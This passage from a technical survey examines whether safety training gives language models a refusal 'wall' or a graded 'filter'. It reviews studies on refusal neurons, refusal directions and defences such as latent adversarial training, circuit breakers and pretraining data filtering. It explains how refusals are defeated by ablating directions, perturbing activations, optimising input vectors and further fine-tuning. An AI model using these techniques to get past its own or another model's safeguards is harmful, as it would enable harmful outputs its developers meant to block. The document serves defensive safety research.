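In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Samyak Jain, who also led the 2023 study of wrappers, worked with Lubana and colleagues on something closer to refusal. They trained small transformers on artificial data that they controlled completely. Each input combined an operation with the material it applied to, much as a request combines "design" with "bomb". Neither part was unsafe by itself. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not.

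Jain and colleagues first trained models to carry out operations that replaced symbols with other symbols. Safety training then taught the models to output a single "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal, whenever the combination of operation and symbols was unsafe. The researchers compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the unwanted one. Where possible, they repeated the measurements on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and their chat versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

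Each input's score was its activation's distance from the average unsafe activation minus its distance from the average safe one, so a positive score means the input was closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after supervised training. The Llama chat models showed a similar pattern, but they also differ from their base models in instruction tuning, so safety training may not explain all of it.

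The unsafe cluster also changed shape. A single direction came to account for nearly 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. If training had added the same vector to every unsafe input, the cluster would have moved without changing shape. The change in shape therefore suggests that different unsafe inputs received different amounts of the new signal, as the suppression view implies. This is not conclusive, because later layers could also have stretched a uniform signal.

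### Directions that the old weights could not produce

To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues looked at the first weight matrix of the feed-forward blocks near the end of the model. They called the matrix before safety training W and the change from that training ΔW.

The null space of a matrix contains the inputs it turns into zero. Its left null space contains the output directions it can never produce. For example, suppose a matrix W turns (x, y) into (x + y, 0). The input (1, −1) becomes (0, 0), so it lies in the null space. The second output coordinate is always zero, so (0, 1) lies in the left null space. Now suppose training adds a change ΔW that turns (x, y) into (0, x − y).

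| Input | Output of W | Output of ΔW | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unsafe: (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

The old weights gave the safe and unsafe inputs the same output. The change in weights doesn't affect the output for the safe input, but it gives the output for the unsafe input a component in a direction where every output was previously always zero.

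Jain and colleagues found approximately this pattern. The outputs of ΔW lay mostly in the left null space of W, and ΔW had a much larger effect on unsafe inputs than on safe ones, where its effect was close to zero. ΔW adds to the old output without removing it. They summarize training as sending unsafe inputs into the null space, which could wrongly suggest that the model wipes them out.

A large component in the left null space is partly expected by chance. The first matrix of a feed-forward block often has four times as many outputs as inputs. At least three quarters of the output dimensions then lie in the left null space, and a random direction would have about 87% of its length there. It is more telling that ordinary instruction tuning produced a much smaller component than safety training did.

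Jain and colleagues also scaled the weight change from safety training, replacing W with W + αΔW. Raising α increased the separation between the clusters, and values above 1 made the supervised model harder to jailbreak without affecting its performance on safe inputs. Safety training can therefore act by degrees, which is consistent with a filter. However, scaling almost any weight change moves activations gradually, so a wall that later layers compute from those activations could produce the same results.

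Their last measurement was sensitivity, the length of the gradient of the model's top logit with respect to its input. Safety training lowered sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. The smallest perturbation that closes a gap is approximately the size of the gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. A gap of 6 requires a perturbation of length 2 if the gradient has length 3, but length 6 if the gradient has length 1. Training could therefore make a refusal harder to flip without widening the gap.

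Jain and colleagues did not measure that distance, because they used the gradient of a single logit rather than of the difference between two. They suggest the drop occurs because a model that gives the same answer to every unsafe input need not respond much to the details. Unsafe inputs that got past the refusal produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so ΔW hardly affected them.

### Base models that already refuse

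Many base models refuse harmful requests, which suggests that safety training does not add something entirely new. Herring and colleagues counted refusals in the base versions of their eight models. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did the same for three base models in *SafeEvo*, using different harmful prompts.

| Base model | Refusals, Herring and colleagues | Refusals, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
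| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.0% (Llama-3.1) | 48.0% (Llama-3) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.4% | – |
| Mistral-7B | – | 15.6% |

The two Llama models with 8 billion parameters are closely related, so the difference between 4% and 48% probably comes more from the prompts and the scoring than from the models. A prompt that looks like a conversation with a polite assistant makes refusal a likely continuation. In one informal test, adding a description of such an assistant to the prompt raised refusals in the base model Pythia 12B from 13% to 100%, though many of these refusals were claims not to understand or not to be capable.

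Developers may have caused some of these refusals without intending to. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba trained Qwen2 partly on instruction data and on text written by earlier Qwen models. Filtering can lead a model to refuse even if nobody adds refusals to the data. Suppose 100 dangerous requests appear in the data, 80 followed by an answer and 20 by a refusal. A filter that removes 75 of the answers leaves 5 answers and 20 refusals, which raises the share of refusals from 20% to 80%.

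Web pages written after the release of ChatGPT contain many examples of its refusals, and a base model trained on those pages can learn to imitate them. This can't fully explain why base models refuse, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of 100 harmful requests in informal experiments. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version, and some looked more like confusion.

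The same experiments tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model produced more refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. In LLaMA 1 7B, adding the direction worked but removing it did not. Safety training may therefore have strengthened an existing mechanism in the two newer models and changed more in the older one. This evidence is tentative because the experiments covered only three models and measured refusal by counting stock phrases.

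### The same layers but mostly different neurons

A base model that refuses may not use the same neurons as the chat model. Herring and colleagues ran their search on the base and chat versions of each model. Ablating the neurons they found mostly changed the topic or wording of a base model's text, but removed refusals in the chat version. They conclude that fine-tuning turned an existing structure into a "refusal gate".

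In six of the eight base models, ablation changed the refusal rate by about four percentage points or less. But these models refused at most 20% of the prompts before ablation, so it had little refusal to remove. The two largest models behaved differently.

| Model | Base: before | Base: after | Chat: before | Chat: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 3.0% | 72.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.4% | 21.2% | 65.7% | 5.1% |

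Ablation removed 75% of refusals in the Llama base model and 83% in its chat version. In Qwen, it removed 40% and 92%. The difference between base and chat models is therefore smaller than Herring and colleagues suggest, at least in large models. Ablation may also have removed some of the base models' refusals by accident, by changing the topic of the reply.

The evidence offered for an existing structure is that the selected neurons sit in late layers both before and after fine-tuning. In Llama-3.2-1B, 82% of the top 200 neurons were in the last three layers before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. But the figures for naming capital cities were similar, at 89% and 86.5%. Neurons that distinguish between prompts seem to concentrate in late layers whatever the task, so their location is weak evidence of whether the base model had a mechanism for refusal.

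Individual neurons changed much more. The base and chat versions shared 17 of the 200 refusal neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 of 200 in Qwen2.5-3B. Herring and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning replacing the circuit. But two random sets of 200 neurons from the last three layers of the Llama model would share only about one, so an overlap of 17 is far above chance. The search also used only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, which could make the selection noisy, and it is unclear how much two searches on the same model would agree.

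Yu and colleagues attached an on/off switch to each unit of the feed-forward blocks in three base models, leaving the weights unchanged. They optimised the switches so that a small set of units would produce refusals while the remaining units would produce harmful answers. The resulting sets contained less than 1% of the units. Each model refused every harmful prompt in a test set when only these units were switched on. Harmful answers to HarmBench requests rose sharply when only these units were switched off.

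| Base model | Harmful answers, unmodified | Harmful answers, set switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that weak refusal circuits exist before safety training. This is hard to judge because choosing which of a huge number of units to keep is itself a kind of training. Their search rewarded refusals from the small set it kept and harmful answers from the rest, so it may have assembled a circuit that the base model does not normally use. Switching off random sets of the same size had much less effect, but those sets had not been optimised for anything. A stricter control would run the same search for a behaviour that the base model never shows. If it found a circuit for that too, the refusal result would be much weaker evidence for their conclusion.

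It would also help to know how the small set responds to harmless questions. A mechanism for refusing harmful requests has to distinguish them from harmless ones, so a set that produces refusals to every request is only generating refusal phrases.

All comparisons of neuron sets call for caution because the same search can find different sets each time it is run. Independent runs on one checkpoint of Llama-3-8B produced sets with an overlap of 26% (shared units divided by distinct units across both sets). Two sets of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their units. Low overlap between a base and a chat model can therefore reflect the search as much as the training.

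Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit through the early stages of safety training, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, which they interpret as gradual drift. Some drift might appear even if the model stayed the same, because each new search adjusts the switches further. Repeating the chain of searches on a single checkpoint would measure how much drift comes from the searches themselves.

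### Attention weights or feed-forward weights?

Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after its full chat training. The only weights that changed by more than their threshold were in the attention heads, and none belonged to the 50 refusal neurons. Yet the average refusal gap on harmful prompts rose from about 4 to about 16. They infer that training changed attention so that it sent a safety signal through FFN neurons that already existed.

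This is possible because attention can make a neuron respond more strongly to harmful requests even when the neuron's own weights stay the same. The same effect could explain why Herring and colleagues found mostly different neurons in the chat models.

The finding about the 50 neurons adds less than it appears to. If no feed-forward weight changed by more than the threshold, any 50 feed-forward neurons would have zero overlap with the changed weights, whatever their role in refusal.

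Jain and colleagues, by contrast, explain refusal through changes to feed-forward weights. The two results conflict less than their descriptions suggest, because Jain and colleagues analysed only those weights and could not have found changes in attention. They also measured the direction of the change, while Liu and colleagues looked for large individual changes.

Many small weight changes can have a large effect if their effects add up. Suppose a neuron reads 4,000 numbers, each of size 1. Changing each of its weights by 0.001, with signs that match the inputs, changes its total input by 4. A threshold of 0.01 would miss all of these weight changes. Liu and colleagues give no value for their threshold in the main account of the experiment, so it is hard to say how much they could have missed.

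Swapping weights would test this directly. An experimenter could give the base model the chat model's attention weights, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the gap, then do the same with the feed-forward weights. If the attention weights alone raised the gap from about 4 to about 16, Liu and colleagues' account would be right for this model. If neither swap alone raised the gap much but both together did, the increase would depend on the two kinds of change in combination.

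Even a clear answer would cover only the difference between a base model and a chat model, and that difference reflects instruction tuning as well as safety training. The synthetic experiments isolate safety training better, but their models are far simpler.

### Different recipes, different circuits

Whether refusal is a wall or a filter may also depend on how developers train the model. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the share of harmful requests, including disguised ones, that got a harmful answer.

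| Model | Base | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

Every method made the models safer, but they produced refusals in different ways. The refusal directions from supervised training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle or later layers after supervised training or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

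Activation patching also showed that the components affecting refusal varied with the model and training method. In Llama after supervised training, the attention head with the largest effect worked against refusal, and this effect was weaker under ORPO and training with reasoning. Training with reasoning concentrated most of the effect in one late feed-forward block. In Gemma, supervised training and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly across the tested components, while training with reasoning made it uneven. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks mattered most under all three methods.

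In Llama, by contrast, the type of component that mattered most depended on the training method. The location of refusal can therefore depend on the training method as well as the model.

ORPO used different training data from the two supervised methods, although Nguyen and colleagues state that only the training method varied. The supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. ORPO's stronger refusals may partly reflect this difference in data. Repeated runs of one Gemma checkpoint with the same settings also gave different outcomes for 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Without several training runs for each method, it is hard to know how much of the difference between circuits is due to the method rather than chance.

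Pretraining can matter too. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) taught two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on examples in the prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining, while others saw mostly one task at first and an equal mix by the end. The researchers then trained the models to refuse one task and continue doing the other.

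The models with the uneven start rarely refused the wrong task, while those with the even mix often did so early in refusal training. This seems to be because of how pretraining arranged the two tasks. The table shows accuracy after ablating the attention part of the second layer, before any refusal training.

| Pretraining | Copy the first symbol | Copy the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 51.9% | 42.9% |
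| Uneven start | 2.1% | 99.1% |

When the two tasks were mixed evenly, both depended on the same attention block, but after an uneven start only one did. Refusal training then built on the components that already performed the tasks instead of adding a separate step at the output. When the tasks shared a pathway, training the model to refuse one also caused refusals on the other.

This is evidence against a wholly new barrier, but only in a toy model where neither task is harmful. The comparison also involves some selection, because Bruijns and colleagues compared refusals only among models that had learned both tasks well. All 100 models with the uneven start met that condition, but only 22 of the 100 with the even mix did.

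### Safety under later training

Later training can weaken refusal even if nobody intends it to. Chat models often give more harmful answers after developers train them further to reason through problems. In a talk, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) argued that such training masks the safety mechanism without erasing it. Pruning neurons associated with reasoning sharply lowered the rate of harmful answers, while pruning random neurons had no effect.

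A simple version of the suppression view can explain this. Suppose the refusal signal s is 10 and the tendency to comply c is 6, so the gap is 4. If reasoning training raises c to 13, the gap falls to −3 and the model complies, even though s has not changed. If pruning then lowers c to 7, the gap rises to 3 and the model refuses again. On the barrier view, refusal should not depend on the size of c, so the training would have to damage the barrier. It is unclear why pruning reasoning neurons would repair that damage.

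But the pruned models may have stopped giving harmful answers because they could no longer reason well enough to produce them. Wang gave no figures for the pruning in the talk, and a lower rate of harmful answers does not show that refusals returned. One would need to count refusals and check that the pruned models still answer difficult harmless questions. Light retraining on harmful prompts also restored safety, with little loss of reasoning. This is consistent with a hidden refusal mechanism, but a model that had lost the old mechanism could also relearn to refuse quickly.

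### The case for a wall

The best evidence for a barrier is that safety training can change a model very selectively. In the synthetic models, it barely affected safe inputs, and for unsafe ones it added a component in directions that the old weights had left empty. In real chat models, Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction often made the models help with harmful requests, while scores on most general tests hardly changed. Both results suggest that safety training leaves most of the model intact and adds a refusal mechanism that can be removed with little other effect.

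A filter can be as selective as a wall. If s(x) is large for harmful requests and near zero for harmless ones, the filter will not change harmless answers, and removing it will restore the tendency to comply. Being able to separate ΔW from the old weights is weak evidence for either view, because subtracting the change from any kind of training recovers the earlier model. The two views differ over whether the signal is binary or varies by degree, and the spread within the unsafe cluster suggests that it varies by degree.

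The barrier view fairly describes many ordinary conversations with a chat model, where the variation may not matter. If s ranges from 12 to 20 and c never exceeds 5, the model refuses every harmful request by a wide margin, and the filter acts like a wall. Once a perturbation or further training brings s close to c, the model will refuse some requests and answer others. For example, when Llama-2 ran without its refusal direction, the standard safety guidelines in its prompt still prevented most harmful answers.

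### The case for a filter

The suppression view better explains where refusal comes from. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, the gap in Qwen2.5-7B was positive before chat training, and refusal training in the toy transformers reused existing pathways. We would not see these results if training had built a stop from nothing. The suppression view would gain further support if refusal counts confirmed that reasoning training masks safety.

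The most serious reply is that the rise in the gap from about 4 to about 16, which looks like an existing signal growing stronger, could equally come from training that placed a fixed stop on top of a weak earlier preference. We can't tell which happened from an average, as these invented figures show.

| Prompt | Gap before training | Gap after, fixed stop | Gap after, graded signal |
|---|---|---|---|
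| Harmless | −6 | −6 | −5 |
| Mildly harmful | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Severely harmful | 6 | 18 | 24 |

The stop and the graded signal both raise the average gap for the two harmful prompts from 4 to 16. The stop adds 12 to each prompt's gap, while the graded signal adds 6 to one and 18 to the other.

Researchers could check this by subtracting the base model's gap from the chat model's gap for each prompt. Under the barrier view, the increase should be near zero for harmless requests and near one fixed value for harmful ones, while under the suppression view it should grow with the severity of the request and be small for borderline cases. Liu and colleagues report only the averages, but the weights of both versions of Qwen2.5-7B are public, and the measurement takes one pass through each model per prompt. Instruction tuning also changes how replies begin, so the cleanest comparison would use a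 model trained to follow instructions without any safety examples.

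## Training that makes refusal harder to flip

If a small perturbation can defeat refusal, different training might make the model withstand larger ones. Researchers have developed several such defences. Each also tests whether refusal is a wall or a filter, because a defence that works must have changed whatever made refusal easy to flip.

The smallest activation change that flips refusal is roughly the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. Training can therefore increase the change required by widening the gap or shrinking the gradient, as these invented figures illustrate.

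| Effect of training | Gap | Gradient length | Smallest flip | Gap after the worst change of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2 | −5 |
| Larger gap | 20 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Lower sensitivity | 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

Both kinds of training double the distance, so you can't tell from the distance alone which one was used. A third kind of defence leaves the refusal unchanged but removes the model's ability to help, so flipping the refusal produces nothing useful.

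### Training against the worst small change

Latent adversarial training (LAT) exposes a model to harmful changes in its activations while it learns. It solves two problems at once:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, and θ is all the weights. The loss L is high when the model assigns a low probability to the desired reply yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change of length ε or less, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to withstand it. If the gap is linear, the worst change lowers it by ε times the length of its gradient, so training favors both a larger gap and a lower sensitivity.

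In this basic form, the inner search only pushes the model away from the refusal, and it may end in gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target, a harmful answer to the same request. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and run the request through the model up to the chosen layer.
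2. Add a change δ to the activations at the request's tokens, and compute how the probability of the harmful answer depends on δ.
3. Move δ so that the harmful answer becomes more probable. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε. Repeat this a few times.
4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the refusal becomes more probable, and the harmful answer less so, while δ is present.
5. To limit side effects, also train on harmless conversations, or penalise changes in the model's predictions on them.

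Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They combined LAT with embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the prompt's token vectors before the first layer. They then gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct direct harmful requests and five kinds of adversarial text.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, average of six tests | MMLU |
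|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 19.6% | 63.8% |
| More refusal training | 0% | 6.0% | 63.9% |
| The same with both adversarial methods | 0% | 1.8% | 61.3% |

This comparison does not separate the effects of the two adversarial methods. But Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding-space training alone in Llama-2 7B, and there adding LAT gave the best average result. The true rates of harmful replies may be lower, because a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the replies the automatic judge counted as harmful were harmless.

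All six tests change the model's input text. They show that training against activation changes also protects against adversarial text, but they don't measure how far the activations now have to move before the model complies.

### A clearer direction to remove

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared activations in three versions of Llama-2 7B: the original chat model, one with embedding-space adversarial training, and one with untargeted LAT at a single early layer. For each version, they took the differences in activations between 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and calculated how much of the variance lay along each main direction. They also computed a difference-in-means refusal direction, removed it as Arditi and colleagues did, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each version refused.

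| Version | Variance, first direction | Variance, second direction | Refusals, own refusal direction removed | Refusals, original model's direction removed | Refusals, LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. The first two directions account for about 74% of the variance after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model. They say that a single vector therefore captures refusal better. However, most of the increase is in the second direction, so removing two directions would be a more informative test of the LAT model than removing one.

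They also conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. After the removal, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests and the original model refused 20.4%, but the confidence intervals overlap. The model with embedding-space training refused 38.1% when its own direction was removed but only 13.7% when the LAT model's direction was removed, so the higher rate came from removing a less effective direction, not from greater robustness.

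Testing each model with its own direction therefore mixes how strongly the model refuses with how good the direction is. Comparing the models on the same direction avoids this, and the LAT model refuses the most with either of the two shared directions. It leads the original model by about six points under the stronger direction, but its lead over the model with embedding-space training is small enough to be chance.

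LAT introduced a weakness because averaging now finds a more effective direction, which also works better on the other two models. The gain in robustness is modest by comparison. After LAT, removing one direction still reduced refusals to about one harmful request in six, so the training seems to have strengthened the existing mechanism without replacing it. Abbas and colleagues did not include a version that received the same training without perturbations, so part of the gain may also come from the extra training itself.

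### A probe for sensitivity

None of these experiments measures sensitivity separately from the gap. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, come closer with a probe based on the probability of the model's own reply. They record the reply y to a harmful prompt x, perturb one layer, and compute how unlikely the same reply has become:

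NLL(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. Suppose the unperturbed model gives the three tokens of a short refusal probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.684, so the NLL is 0.38. If a perturbation lowers the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the NLL rises to 1.82. A large rise from a given perturbation means the reply is sensitive to it.

The probe doesn't need a list of refusal words or an example of a harmful answer. But the NLL also rises when the model refuses in different words or produces nonsense, so it measures how much the reply changes, not whether the new reply is harmful. Gu and colleagues used a language model to judge harmfulness, and its judgments matched human labels on 79 of 100 replies.

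They describe their perturbations as small, but each is as long as the activation it is added to. Each perturbation is a random vector rescaled so that its coordinates have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's, which also makes the two vectors equal in length. That length is within the range Korznikov and colleagues used for random steps and far above the minimum needed along a good direction.

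### Patching the fragile layers

Gu and colleagues then trained models to withstand these perturbations, using a method they call layer-wise adversarial patch training. They had already recorded, for each prompt, the layers where a perturbation broke refusal. For each of these prompt-layer pairs, they added a new random vector at that layer and trained the model to give its original safe reply anyway. The training took only 20 steps.

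Afterwards, they averaged the new weights with the old ones:

θ = λ·θ(patched) + (1 − λ)·θ(original)

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five points of the original. The table shows the three instruction-tuned models. "Harmful replies" means the share at the single most fragile layer.

| Model | λ | Harmful replies, before → after | GSM8K (mathematics) | CommonsenseQA |
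|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

Performance on CommonsenseQA drops only slightly, partly because Gu and colleagues chose λ to keep the drop small. This choice reduced the safety gain in Llama-3.1-8B, where only a tenth of the patch fitted within the limit and harmful replies hardly fell.

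Patch training draws changes at random, whereas LAT searches for the worst one. The tests of the patched models also used random changes. In the unpatched Llama-3.1-8B, vectors chosen with the gradient broke 82% of refusals at the most fragile layer, compared with 41% for random ones. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the smallest change that would flip a patched model.

It is also hard to say what the patch changed. Gu and colleagues compared patched models only with the originals, so some of the improvement could come from the 20 extra steps of training on safe replies. They report gains on two further sets of harmful prompts as a sign that the method generalises. On one set, harmful replies from Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 63% to 16%. On the other, which consists of AdvBench prompts, the unpatched Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies 45% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, this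 model almost never gives harmful replies without a perturbation, and it is unclear whether the models were perturbed in these tests.

### Disrupting the harmful answer

LAT and patch training both strengthen the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop the model from producing harmful text even when the refusal has already failed. They fine-tuned a copy of the model with two losses, comparing its activations with those of the frozen original:

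rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h_original − h_new‖, on harmless text

The first loss pushes the activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to their original directions, and the second keeps all other activations in place. During training, the weight on the first falls by half while the weight on the second rises from zero to the same level. The harmful examples often contain only an answer, without the request, so the disruption should start when the model begins to write something harmful, whatever came before it in the conversation.

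The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were striking.

| Test | Original | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, direct requests | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers, reply already begun | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Harmful answers, refusal direction altered in the activations | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Harmful answers, input vectors optimised | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% |
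| MT-Bench (conversation quality, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The third row is the most relevant to the dispute. Altering the refusal direction made the original model answer nearly all harmful requests, but the same kind of intervention seldom worked on the new model. Something other than the refusal now prevented the answers, perhaps a second barrier behind the first or a loss of the ability to help.

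The rerouting loss does not determine whether training removes information from the activations or leaves it all there in a form the later layers can't use. For example, rotating the vector (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to the original and brings the loss to zero. Rotating it back recovers everything the original contained.

Protection also depended on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, each worked best on its own category, and those trained on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalized less well to the others. This suggests that the training disrupts particular kinds of content more than a general ability to be harmful.

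Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with optimised input vectors on the two published models, based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A better search raised the success rates from the 9.6% and 15.7% reported by Zou and colleagues to 51.7% and 57.2%. When Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 replies to each request during the search and counted the request as broken if any reply was harmful, the rate was 100% for both models. They checked by hand 20 of the replies judged harmful and found one error, so judging errors explain little of the rise.

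The result does not show that circuit breakers are useless, because the search put no limit on the size of the change and three ordinary models without circuit breakers also failed on every request. Circuit breakers may still have increased the size of the change needed to flip refusal, but neither study reports how far the input vectors had to move.

### A margin is not a guarantee

The two evaluations of circuit breakers disagree so much because a search can only show that a flip exists. If it finds one, the distance to that flip is an upper limit on the smallest flipping change, but a failed search sets no limit. If one search finds a flip at a distance of 8 and a better one finds another at 2, the upper limit has dropped, but the model has not become weaker.

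A guarantee would need a lower limit on the size of a change that can close the gap. Suppose the gap is 10 and someone proves that its gradient is never longer than 5 anywhere nearby. Then no change shorter than 2 can close the gap, whatever its direction. None of the studies of LAT, patch training or circuit breakers proves such a limit. LAT has the form of a worst-case guarantee, but its inner search takes a limited number of gradient steps and may miss the worst change. Even a proof would cover only changes up to the stated size, at the stated layers and token positions.

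No guarantee is possible without a limit on the size of the perturbation. If the gap is linear and its gradient isn't zero, a long enough step will always flip its sign. Complete protection from arbitrarily large perturbations would require a model with no harmful answer to give.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining data is the closest anyone has come to that. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) targeted knowledge of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%.

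The study measures knowledge rather than refusal, because none of the models had chat training. The test uses multiple-choice questions about biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

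O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by changing the weights. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They think getting suitable text may be the real obstacle, because the people who built this dataset and its tests put the cost at over $200,000.

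Further training on biology text teaches biology, so a filtered model that slowly improves may be learning the subject for the first time. Training on unrelated text is a better test of whether knowledge was hidden or absent. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to the topic, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The unrelated text could not have supplied the missing biology, so the models with circuit breakers must already have had it. This is strong evidence that circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that filtering removes, at least for this kind of knowledge.

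Like circuit breaking, LAT seems to leave most of the knowledge it is meant to remove in the model. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget biology and cybersecurity, then retrained it repeatedly on the same two examples. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost performance without LAT and 60% with it. Two examples can't teach two whole subjects, so most of the knowledge had survived. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

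A model that resists changes to its weights may not be equally resistant to changes to its activations. O'Brien and colleagues tested both kinds of change, along with information in the prompt.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Activations changed, options shown | Weaker | Stronger, when combined with LAT |
| Activations changed, options hidden | Stronger | Weaker |
| Weights changed, unrelated text | Holds | Fails quickly |
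| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Weights changed and answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

The first row is surprising because changing activations should not be able to restore a fact that the weights do not contain. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The result with the options hidden supports this, because those tricks are of little use there.

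The fourth row shows the main limit of filtering: a filtered model lacks the facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, although its user could often find them too. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts this way, until further training on biology text restored the ability.

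Filtering also doesn't change a model's willingness to help. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which models trained without toxic and generally harmful text were sometimes easier to break than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with a harmful request, which require no particular knowledge. If so, a chat model built on filtered data would still need to learn to refuse, and a perturbation could flip its refusals as easily as any other model's. The model would then answer, but with the crucial facts missing or wrong unless the user had included them in the prompt.
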